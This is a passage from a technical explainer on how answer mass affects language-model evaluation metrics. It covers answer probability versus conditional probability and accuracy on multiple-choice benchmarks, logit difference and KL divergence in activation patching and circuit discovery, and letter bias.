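$$P(c \mid x) = M \times \frac{P(c \mid x)}{M}$$

or, in the example, 0.03 = 0.04 × 0.75. Answer probability therefore combines how much probability the model puts on answers with how well it chooses among them. Suppose further training stops the model from ever starting with a line break and changes nothing else. The other probabilities must grow to fill the gap, so Canberra rises from 0.03 to 0.058 and Sydney from 0.01 to 0.019. Answer probability has nearly doubled, while conditional answer probability and answer-set accuracy are exactly as before.

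Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of base models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. One family, Pythia, included eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points during training. For each question and each family, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. A correlation near one means the score on that question rises steadily as training compute increases.

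On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities preserves their order, so it did not affect rank correlations. Restricting the probability to the listed options, which gives a conditional probability, reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations again. In more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers checked, log-probability correlated best with computation, followed by probability, conditional probability and accuracy.

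Conditional answer probability is a continuous score, so the fall from 90% to 40% cannot be due to accuracy being all or nothing, a common explanation for erratic benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the conditional probabilities, and it did not restore the lost correlation.

Their explanation is that the score now depends on the wrong options as well. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question has a conditional probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, each has 0.2 and the model is right. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model is wrong. The model is always right when the correct answer's conditional probability is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

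Accuracy can also change without any change in answer probability when the answer mass is low. Suppose a model gives 0.03 to the correct answer and 0.02 to each of two wrong ones, so it is right. If 0.015 moves from one wrong option to the other, they have 0.035 and 0.005, and the model is now wrong. The answer mass, answer probability and conditional answer probability are all unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that such shifts need not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between wrong options matters only when one of them is close in probability to the correct answer.

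Part of the last drop, from conditional probability to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question takes only two values. Even if every model below some level of computation gets the question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the rank correlation can reach only about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch happens in the middle half of the models. Accuracy can therefore have a low correlation even when models improve in an orderly way. This limit does not apply to conditional probability, so the explanation about wrong options is still needed for the larger drop.

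Being more predictable does not make answer probability the better measure of knowledge. It can follow computation closely just because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. The unpredictable part of the conditional score includes whether the model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones, which is what a multiple-choice test is meant to measure.

### Two models that the metrics rank differently

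Suppose a second model receives the Canberra prompt and gives Canberra a probability of 0.45 and Sydney 0.50.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra (answer probability) | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Probability of Sydney | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Answer mass | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Conditional answer probability | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Choice within the answer set | Canberra (right) | Sydney (wrong) |
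| Top token | line break (wrong) | Sydney (wrong) |

Model 2 scores much higher than Model 1 on answer probability but lower on conditional answer probability and answer-set accuracy. Both models score zero on top-token accuracy, Model 1 because it does not start with an answer and Model 2 because it starts with the wrong one.

Answer probability is higher for Model 2 because its answer mass is about 24 times as high, which more than makes up for its poorer choice among the answers. This is the relevant number for someone who will sample one response and wants to know how likely it is to begin with the right answer. But it doesn't show how often the model answers wrongly. Model 2 currently answers "Sydney" half the time. If that 0.50 moved to a line break, those wrong answers would disappear, but answer probability would still be 0.45.

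Answer-set accuracy depends only on which answer in the set has the highest probability. Model 1 would get the same credit if Sydney had 0.0299 instead of 0.01. Conditional answer probability reflects the margin, but neither measure can distinguish Model 1 from a model that puts 0.75 on Canberra and 0.25 on Sydney. If the aim is to learn which city a model associates more strongly with the question, Model 1 has the better result, provided that it would still prefer the same city under a prompt that made it answer. Renormalising the probabilities means assuming that it would.

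Answer probability is the answer mass times the conditional probability, so its average over many questions gives more weight to questions with high answer mass. For example, a question with an answer mass of 0.9 and a conditional probability of 0.6 contributes 0.54 to the total. A question with an answer mass of 0.01 and a conditional probability of 0.9 contributes only 0.009, even though the model favours the correct answer more strongly relative to the other answers.

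Some published "probabilities" also include a correction for length, which breaks the simple relation between the metrics. In one of their versions, Qian and colleagues divide each log-probability by the number of characters in the answer, then exponentiate the result. Canberra has eight letters and Sydney six, so Model 1's values of 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.65 and 0.46. These are no longer probabilities of anything the model might write, and Canberra's share of their sum falls from 0.75 to 0.58.

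Rankings of real models can reverse too. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, which differed only in their training data, in two setups. One used the cloze formulation and accuracy, and the other used lettered options and answer probability corrected for length. The two rankings were largely opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the training dataset that ranked best in the cloze setup ranked worst in the other. The setups also differed in how they combined tasks, so the choice of metric is only one possible cause.

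### When accuracy at low answer mass is informative

Low answer mass does not by itself turn answer-set accuracy into noise. Accuracy depends on the ratios between the answers' probabilities, and these ratios can be meaningful however small the probabilities are. Small probabilities also don't cause numerical problems, because evaluators compare log-probabilities, and a probability of $10^{-15}$ has a log-probability of about −34.5.

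Wiegreffe and colleagues' MMLU results for GPT-3 curie confirm this. Guessing on 1,140 questions would give 25% accuracy with a standard error of 1.3 points. With the question alone, curie scored 34.2%, about seven standard errors above chance, at an answer mass of only 2.6%. With lettered options, its answer mass was close to one, but its 26.4% accuracy is hard to tell from guessing, so in this case the accuracy measured at low answer mass was the informative one.

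A model can beat chance without using the question if right answers are more probable than wrong ones as text, whatever the question is. A better baseline is the same model's accuracy with the question removed. In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, average accuracy on MMLU without the question was 24% or 30%, depending on whether the prompt listed the options. A score of 34% is 9 points above the 25% expected by chance, but only 4 points above a baseline of 30%.

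Results for individual questions are much less reliable than the total. Canberra's threefold lead over Sydney could easily disappear if the evaluator changed the wording. In the bar example from Holtzman and colleagues, replacing "3 AM" with "3:30AM" changed the probability of a whole clause by a factor of about 55, although a one-word answer may be more stable. A researcher can repeat the test with several prompts and keep only the preferences that appear in all of them. Averaging over many questions removes accidental errors but not a consistent preference for short or common answers.

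Differences in accuracy are hardest to distinguish from noise when small models, or successive versions of one model, all score near chance. At 30% on 1,140 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that one model is better. The correct answer may also be becoming more probable relative to the other options on hundreds of questions, but accuracy will not change until it becomes the most probable option on some of them. This helps explain why Qian and colleagues found accuracy the least informative of the metrics they compared for small models early in training.

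## What does it do to logit difference and KL divergence?

Researchers often use logit difference or KL divergence to measure the effect of altering part of a model. Logit difference depends only on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so it can be the same whether the answers are likely or very unlikely. KL divergence adds up changes over the whole vocabulary, so at low answer mass it mostly reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens that do not answer the question.

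### How activation patching works

The components of a language model communicate through activations, which are lists of numbers that later components read. The main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test whether a component affects the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

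1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", which it should continue with "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one.

If the patched run favours "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this run for every component and compares the effects, usually to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour.

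Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them in a clean run doesn't remove the answer, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings it back.

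Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with the same words in Italian locates those that handle the language. In a base model, a component that leads the model to treat the text as a question to answer will probably behave the same way in two prompts that both ask questions, so patching between them will not reveal it. To find it, the researcher needs a pair in which only one prompt calls for an answer.

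### The logit difference is a ratio of two probabilities

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the corrupted prompt asks for its largest city, which is Sydney. The logit difference is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". The softmax divides by the same sum for both cities, so that sum cancels:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_C - z_S = \ln P(C) - \ln P(S) = \ln \frac{P(C)}{P(S)}$$

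In the Canberra example, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, so the logit difference is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. It is also 1.10 for probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, and for 0.75 and 0.25, although the answer mass in the three cases is 0.04, 0.0004 and 1.

If the answer set contains only these two tokens, the logit difference also determines the conditional answer probability, which is $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$, or 0.75 here. Reporting the logit difference is therefore equivalent to reporting a probability renormalised over the two answers.

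Patching studies often rescale the result so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, extends this score to numbers that span several tokens by replacing each logit with the log-probability of the whole answer. Any length penalty that is the same in every run cancels in the subtractions.

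### Reasons to ignore the rest of the vocabulary

Much of the evidence on patching metrics comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The base model GPT-2 small does this well. Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names. This head would make "Mary" more probable, but it would not help explain why the model chooses Mary over John. The logit difference excludes the head's effect because both names' logits rise equally.

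In the Canberra example, if a component adds 2 to the logits of both cities, Canberra's probability rises from 0.03 to about 0.18, but the logit difference stays at 1.10. A researcher who measured only Canberra's probability could mistake a component that raises the logits of city names in general for one that stores a fact about Australia.

Heimersheim and Nanda add a reason based on how these networks compute. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates the logits from the final total, so a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount. The effect of that change on probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to Canberra's logit alone raises its probability from 0.03 to 0.19, a gain of 16 percentage points. If Canberra starts at 0.0003, the gain is only 0.2 points. The logit difference rises by 2 in both cases, so using it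 makes a component's effect easier to compare across prompts with different answer masses.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads, which make it worse at IOI. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping a name, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. A patch cannot push a probability below zero, so no head's average effect could be more negative than −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and one of the two heads went undetected with an effect of −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head. The logit difference could detect both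 heads in both tests. A base model with low answer mass may already give the right answer a probability of 0.03 or less on the clean prompt, so that probability has just as little room to fall.

The choice of metric also affected their results on factual recall. They patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger base model, on 145 pairs of prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower. They divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total effect at its middle tokens.

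| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| swapping the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the last token looks more important than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less important when measured by logit difference. This matters because an influential earlier account of factual recall gave the last token a special role. Some of the gap may come from components that make place names in general more probable, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the nonlinear conversion of logits into probabilities.

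The metrics agree on many components. With swapped names on the IOI task, both logit difference and KL divergence detected the two negative heads, three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name, and one of the two heads that spot repeated patterns. Probability gave the same counts, except that it missed one of the negative heads.

### What the logit difference leaves out

A logit difference of 1.10 does not show whether the model is likely to write either answer. If the probabilities are 0.0003 for Canberra and 0.0001 for Sydney, only one continuation in 2,500 would begin with either city. A researcher could explain in detail how the model chooses between them even though the choice almost never affects its output. The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. A patch that made "Melbourne" the most probable city would not change the difference between Canberra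 and Sydney if it shifted both logits equally.

The logit difference can also give credit for damage. Suppose the corrupted prompt reverses the two probabilities, so that Sydney has 0.03 and Canberra 0.01. The logit difference is then −1.10, compared with 1.10 in the clean run. Now suppose a patch disrupts the model so badly that it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each city has a probability of 0.00001, and the logit difference is 0. The restoration score is

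$$R = \frac{0 - (-1.10)}{1.10 - (-1.10)} = 0.5$$

By this measure, the patch restored half of the behaviour, yet it made Canberra a thousand times *less* probable than in the corrupted run. The score rose only because Sydney's probability fell by an even larger factor. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk in corrupted runs, where the wrong answer usually starts out more probable and so has more probability to lose. They recommend checking the log-probability of each answer separately.

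Another problem is that logit difference doesn't reflect answer mass, so two prompts can have the same logit difference even though the model is far more likely to answer one of them. The probability difference, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, distinguishes them. It is 0.02 in the Canberra example, but only 0.0002 when the probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0001. If there are several right or wrong answers, the researcher can compare the total probability of the right answers with that of the wrong ones.

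However, this measure has the same weakness as answer probability. For two answers, it equals the answer mass times the difference between their conditional probabilities, here 0.04 × 0.5, so it may rise only because the answer mass has risen.

### Splitting KL divergence into three parts

KL divergence compares two complete probability distributions. In patching, the reference distribution $P$ usually comes from the clean run or the unaltered model, and $Q$ comes from the run with the intervention:

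$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

KL divergence is a sum over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each token's term is weighted by $P(i)$, so a token that is improbable in the reference run contributes little, even if its probability changes by a large factor.

To see the effect of answer mass, write the probability of each answer token as the answer mass times its share of that mass, $P(i) = M_P \, P_A(i)$. Likewise, write the probability of every other token as $P(i) = (1 - M_P)\, P_O(i)$, where $P_O(i)$ is its share of the remainder. Do the same for $Q$. The logarithm of each ratio then splits into two terms, one for the change in mass and one for the change in shares. For an answer token,

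$$\ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} = \ln \frac{M_P}{M_Q} + \ln \frac{P_A(i)}{Q_A(i)}$$

Adding up over the vocabulary gives

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = D_{\text{mass}} + M_P \, D(P_A \,\|\, Q_A) + (1 - M_P)\, D(P_O \,\|\, Q_O)$$

$$D_{\text{mass}} = M_P \ln \frac{M_P}{M_Q} + (1 - M_P) \ln \frac{1 - M_P}{1 - M_Q}$$

The term $D_{\text{mass}}$ measures the change in how likely the model is to answer. $D(P_A \,\|\, Q_A)$ measures the change in its choice among the answers, and $D(P_O \,\|\, Q_O)$ measures the change among all other tokens. When the answer mass is 0.04, $D(P_A \,\|\, Q_A)$ has a weight of 0.04 and $D(P_O \,\|\, Q_O)$ has a weight of 0.96.

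Suppose an intervention swaps the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney and changes nothing else. Sydney, the wrong answer, is now three times as likely as Canberra. The KL divergence within the answers is $0.75 \ln 3 + 0.25 \ln \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 0.549 nats. Multiplying this by the answer mass gives the total KL divergence, 0.022 nats.

A different intervention leaves the probabilities of both cities unchanged but lowers the line break from 0.48 to 0.24 and scales up the other tokens proportionally, from a total of 0.48 to 0.72. The KL divergence is $0.48 \ln 2 + 0.48 \ln \tfrac{2}{3}$, or 0.138 nats. This is about six times the KL divergence from reversing the answer, although the model's treatment of the question has not changed. If the two cities had a total probability of 0.96 instead of 0.04, reversing the answer would have produced a KL divergence of 0.53 nats.

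Patching scores have the same problem. Zhang and Nanda define the KL effect of a patch as the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run. In this example, the corrupted prompt swaps the two cities, so a patch that perfectly restored the clean run would score only 0.022. A patch that failed to restore the cities and also shifted the line breaks would score −0.138. A researcher ranking components by the absolute size of their effects would rank the second patch's component above the first's.

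*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if no token's probability falls below $\tau$, a measure of the squared distance between two models' logits is at most $4(\ln \tau)^2/\tau$ times their KL divergence. This multiplier is about 8,500 when $\tau$ is 0.01 and about 3.4 million when $\tau$ is 0.0001. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees little about the logits of improbable tokens, which include the answers when answer mass is low.

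### Why some researchers prefer KL divergence

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) chose KL divergence for ACDC, a program that searches for circuits. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the network, replacing the signal at each connection with one from a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

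One of their reasons is that KL divergence works for any next-token prediction, without the researcher having to name a wrong answer. Another is that a search can push the logit difference too far. In some searches on the IOI task, ACDC and similar methods found circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Such a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's predictions, whether it makes the right answer more or less probable.

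Conmy and colleagues also found that matching the model's logit difference with ACDC was unstable. In one run of an early version that maximised the logit difference, the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, so it could be above or below the model's. When it is above, a matching rule discards components that it would otherwise keep. ACDC found the negative name movers when it used KL divergence with a very low threshold, but did not find them at any threshold when it used the logit difference. However, the low-threshold circuit also included several heads that the original study of the task had not identified.

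To compare the metrics, they measured how well three search methods recovered circuits that other researchers had published. A score of 1 means a method perfectly separates the published connections from the rest, and a random ranking scores about 0.5. The task metric is the logit difference for IOI and Docstring, in which a small model completes variable names in Python documentation. It is a probability difference for Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

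| Task | ACDC: KL | ACDC: task metric | Subnetwork probing: KL | Subnetwork probing: task metric | Head importance: KL | Head importance: task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

KL divergence did much better for ACDC on two of the tasks and for subnetwork probing on IOI. The other differences were small, and most favoured the task metric. So the advantage depends on the search method as well as the task. The published circuits are also imperfect standards, because they may omit some connections and include unnecessary ones.

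A circuit can have a moderate KL divergence and still get the answers wrong. The Docstring results include both KL divergence and logit difference for several circuits. A negative logit difference means that, on average, a wrong variable name scores higher than the right one.

| Docstring circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
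| ACDC using KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC using logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC using KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The 34-connection circuit came from a search that used KL divergence throughout, yet it reverses the model's preference. The search that used the logit difference found a circuit closer to the full model on both measures, but that circuit has nearly three times as many connections, which may explain the improvement.

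The IOI circuit shows the reverse pattern. The published circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so both strongly prefer the right name. Its KL divergence from the model is 0.44 nats. If every prompt had these average logit differences, the change in the two names' relative probabilities would account for less than 0.01 nats, even at an answer mass of one. The rest would have to come from other tokens or from a change in the total probability of the two names. Real prompts vary around the average, so the names' true contribution is probably larger, but a KL divergence of 0.44 does not mean that the circuit chooses badly between them.

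Low answer mass would make ACDC's use of KL divergence riskier. In their main IOI example, Conmy and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0575. If ACDC applied that threshold to the Canberra prompt alone, with the rest of the network intact, it would discard a connection even though removing it swaps the two cities, because the resulting KL divergence is only 0.022. It would keep a connection whose removal shifts probability from line breaks to other tokens, because that KL divergence is 0.138. The resulting circuit could therefore describe how the model formats text while omitting how it chooses a capital.

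Researchers partly avoid this problem by choosing tasks where an answer is the natural continuation of the prompt. The Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" naturally continues with two more digits, while a test question can be continued in many more ways. On a sample of Greater-Than prompts, GPT-2 small gave valid years a total probability 84 percentage points higher than invalid ones. The answer mass includes both, so it must have averaged at least 0.84.

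KL divergence also has numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found infinite values for the base model Pythia-160M. In theory, the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a computer rounds extremely small values down to zero, and the formula then divides by zero. Working directly with log-probabilities should usually prevent this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that KL-based measures also become unstable when a model is almost certain of its answer, as can happen after reinforcement learning.

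It is also hard to say what counts as a large KL divergence. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) reports a median of 0.40 bits per byte between models and their fine-tuned versions, but those divergences are averaged over ordinary text. For a single answer position, the divergence between the clean and corrupted runs is a more useful reference point.

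### Alternatives

To track the choice among answers, a researcher can compute the KL divergence within the answer set, $D(P_A \,\|\, Q_A)$, without multiplying it by the answer mass. Swapping Canberra and Sydney then gives a divergence of 0.549 nats at any answer mass, and moving probability between line breaks and other tokens gives zero. Unlike a single logit difference, this measure can cover many answers. But it does not show whether a change shifted probability toward or away from the right answer, and like the logit difference it does not measure how likely the model is to answer.

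Log-odds instead compare the right answer with everything else the model might write:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = z_C - \ln \sum_{j \neq C} e^{z_j}$$

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this measure to study how Llama-2 chat models suppress a word that the prompt forbids. They count upper- and lower-case variants of a word as the same answer. They prefer log-odds to probability because if a component adds $c$ to the answer's logit and leaves the others alone, the log-odds rise by exactly $c$, whatever the starting probability. For example, raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22, but the probability changes by less than one percentage point.

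One of their examples also shows why it can be useful to compare an answer with the whole vocabulary. Llama-2-13b-chat gave "California" a probability of 93.9% when asked which state contains the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers described the assistant as "from California", the most probable response became "Sure thing!", at 47.5%. The log-odds of "California" would fall as "Sure thing!" gained probability, whereas the logit difference between "California" and "Florida" would not show where that probability had gone.

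However, *Forbidden Facts* includes only questions that the model answers correctly with a probability above 50% when the right answer is not forbidden. At low answer mass, log-odds lose most of their advantage. When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to one, so the log-odds are almost equal to the log-probability. For Canberra, the log-odds are −3.48 and the log-probability is −3.51. Nearly all of the remaining probability is then on text that does not answer the question. If Sydney's logit rises to equal Canberra's, the logit difference falls from 1.10 to 0, but Canberra's log-odds fall by only 0.02.

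Reporting the answer mass beside the logit difference preserves both kinds of information. The table applies several measures to the Canberra prompt after different interventions. In the third intervention, the answers become ten times as probable and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink proportionally.

| Intervention | Logit difference | Answer mass | Log-odds of Canberra | KL, whole vocabulary | KL within the answers |
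|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.10 | 0.04 | −3.48 | 0 | 0 |
| swap the cities | −1.10 | 0.04 | −4.60 | 0.022 | 0.549 |
| move half the line-break probability to other tokens | 1.10 | 0.04 | −3.48 | 0.138 | 0 |
| make the answers ten times as probable | 1.10 | 0.40 | −0.85 | 0.359 | 0 |
| spread probability evenly over 100,000 tokens | 0 | 0.00002 | −11.5 | over 5 | 0.131 |

The logit difference and the answer mass together distinguish every case except a shift of probability among the non-answers, which may not matter to someone studying the question. They also reveal the false positive, because the answer mass drops sharply when the patch flattens the distribution. With two answers, these two numbers determine both answers' probabilities. Both can be computed from the existing output without running the model again. With more than two answers, the KL divergence within the answer set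 can replace the logit difference.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) come close to this approach in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of multiple-choice questions. They report both logits and probabilities for the answer letters, and they also plot the highest-scoring token outside the answer set, which shows when an answer letter overtakes the rest of the vocabulary. When they labelled the options with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of some models first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. These models switched to the right set of letters only in later layers, a change that a logit difference between Q and Z would not have revealed.

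Counting changed answers is also useful, because a patch can halve the logit difference on every prompt without changing the preferred answer on any of them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share of predictions that a patch flips and the average fall in the logit difference.

### How far do faithfulness scores depend on the metric?

Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. They usually disable everything outside the circuit and compare its output with the full model's. The original IOI study reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes to the method and got very different scores, some above 100% and some below zero.

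Some of the variation came from the order of averaging and calculating percentages. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

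The method of disabling components also affects which task the circuit has to perform. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over similar prompts, which preserves any information those prompts share. On IOI prompts, that includes the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this information too. Miller and colleagues therefore advise zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for finding one that only chooses which name.

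The same distinction applies to a base model given a test question. Mean ablation and the logit difference both exclude the decision to answer. Combining them is a sound way to study how the model chooses between Canberra and Sydney, but it cannot explain why the model usually writes a line break instead. Explaining that requires an intervention that disturbs the decision to answer and a metric that includes the answer mass.

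Recent circuit studies give less reason to worry about the choice of metric alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that KL divergence correlated highly with its other measure of faithfulness, circuit error, in all its experiments. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used logit differences for single-token answers and probability differences for the rest. Additional runs with KL divergence led to qualitatively similar conclusions.

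A circuit's measured accuracy can also depend heavily on which connections the test keeps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia base models on a task where the model must continue a sequence it has already seen. A common test keeps every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, including those the search did not select. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. They also found that circuits with different connections could carry out the same computation, so a change of metric that alters the list of connections does not necessarily reveal a different mechanism.

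The agreement between metrics may not extend to prompts with low answer mass. Conmy and colleagues describe the usual first step in circuit research as choosing a clearly defined behaviour and collecting prompts that elicit it. This favours tasks in which the answer is the natural continuation, such as copying a sequence or completing a year. On these tasks, the answers carry much of the weight in the KL divergence, so the two metrics should often move together. At an answer mass of 0.04, other tokens carry 96% of the weight, and the metrics would agree only if changes among those tokens tracked changes among the answers. A direct test would measure the same components on the same questions while varying only how strongly the prompt calls for an answer.

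## Does renormalising over the answers solve the problem?

Renormalising makes a score independent of how likely the model is to answer at all. The evaluator divides each answer's probability by the answer mass, so in the Canberra example 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.75 and 0.25. These numbers correctly describe the model's output after that prompt, but they may not show how the model would choose if it were answering the question.

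### The assumption behind the number

Suppose a researcher samples many continuations and discards those that begin with neither city. Given the model's probabilities, about three quarters of the rest will begin with "Canberra". Reading 0.75 as the model's answer to the question also assumes that the ratio of three to one would stay the same if the model put all its probability on answers.

The assumption can fail because answer tokens also occur in text that doesn't answer the question. Let $w$ be the probability that the model's continuation is an attempt to answer. The probability of an answer token $a$ is then

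$$P(a \mid x) = w \, P(a \mid x, \text{answering}) + (1-w)\, P(a \mid x, \text{not answering})$$

The researcher wants to compare the size of the first term across answers, but renormalisation uses the whole sum. The second term is probably small for city names, but it can be large for the letter "A", which is also a common English word.

Suppose that in the multiple-choice version of the question, where A is Sydney and B is Canberra, the model picks B 80% of the time when it answers. If it answers in only 4% of continuations, those answers contribute 0.032 to the probability of "B" and 0.008 to that of "A". Suppose also that 5% of the other continuations begin with the word "A", as in "A common mistake is to say Sydney". They add 0.048 to "A", bringing it to 0.056. After renormalisation, A has 0.64 and B has 0.36, so the evaluator records the wrong answer. If the model answered in 90% of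 continuations, the same calculation would give B about 0.80, close to its true share.

The ratio may also depend on how the answer begins. In experiments by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems depended on the opening words of its response. Those openings led to different amounts of reasoning, so the effect on a one-word answer is probably smaller. Even so, the answers the model gives immediately after "Answer:" may not represent the answers it would give in other forms.

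### Letter bias

*The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested five models for bias towards particular answer letters. The prompt contained no question, every option was the word "choice", and the text ended with "the best answer choice is (". Averaged over all 24 orders of the letters, every model favoured A.

They then grouped the MMLU questions by their correct letter. GPT-2 was right almost every time when the correct answer was A and almost never otherwise. This pattern isn't visible in its overall accuracy of 23.1%, which looks like ordinary guessing. Mistral and SOLAR had a weaker form of the same bias, while the two LLaMA models' accuracy did not differ significantly between letters.

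The use of "A" as an English article cannot fully explain why a model favours that letter. Moore and colleagues avoided an empty prompt so that the model would not treat "A" as an article, and an article is unlikely after "the best answer choice is (". So a model can favour a letter even while it is choosing an option, and a higher answer mass would not remove that bias.

To separate knowledge from letter preference, Moore and colleagues made four versions of MMLU, each with one letter that is never correct. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four, so a model that always picks A scores zero. GPT-2 scored 0.7%. Mistral fell from 39.3% on the ordinary test to 27.3%, but Llama 3 fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%. They also tried comparing the probability of the same word, "best", after "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the" and so on. Some letter preference remained, and Llama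 3's accuracy on the ordinary test dropped to 34.1%.

The cause of letter bias is uncertain. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the suggestion that models favour "A" because it is more common in English than "D". In its own tests, however, some models avoided D instead of favouring A, and the design could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the option's position. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment that moved the letters between positions and found that the letter mattered more than the position.

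An evaluator can reduce the bias by changing the order of the options. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents each four-option question in four rotations, so that every option appears once under every letter, and then adds up each option's log-probabilities. If the bias adds a fixed amount to a letter's log-probability, it cancels because all four options receive the same total. The word "A" in the Canberra example instead adds a fixed amount to the *probability*, so its effect does not cancel. Swapping the two cities and combining the results would correctly pick Canberra, but by 2.4 to one instead of the true four to one.

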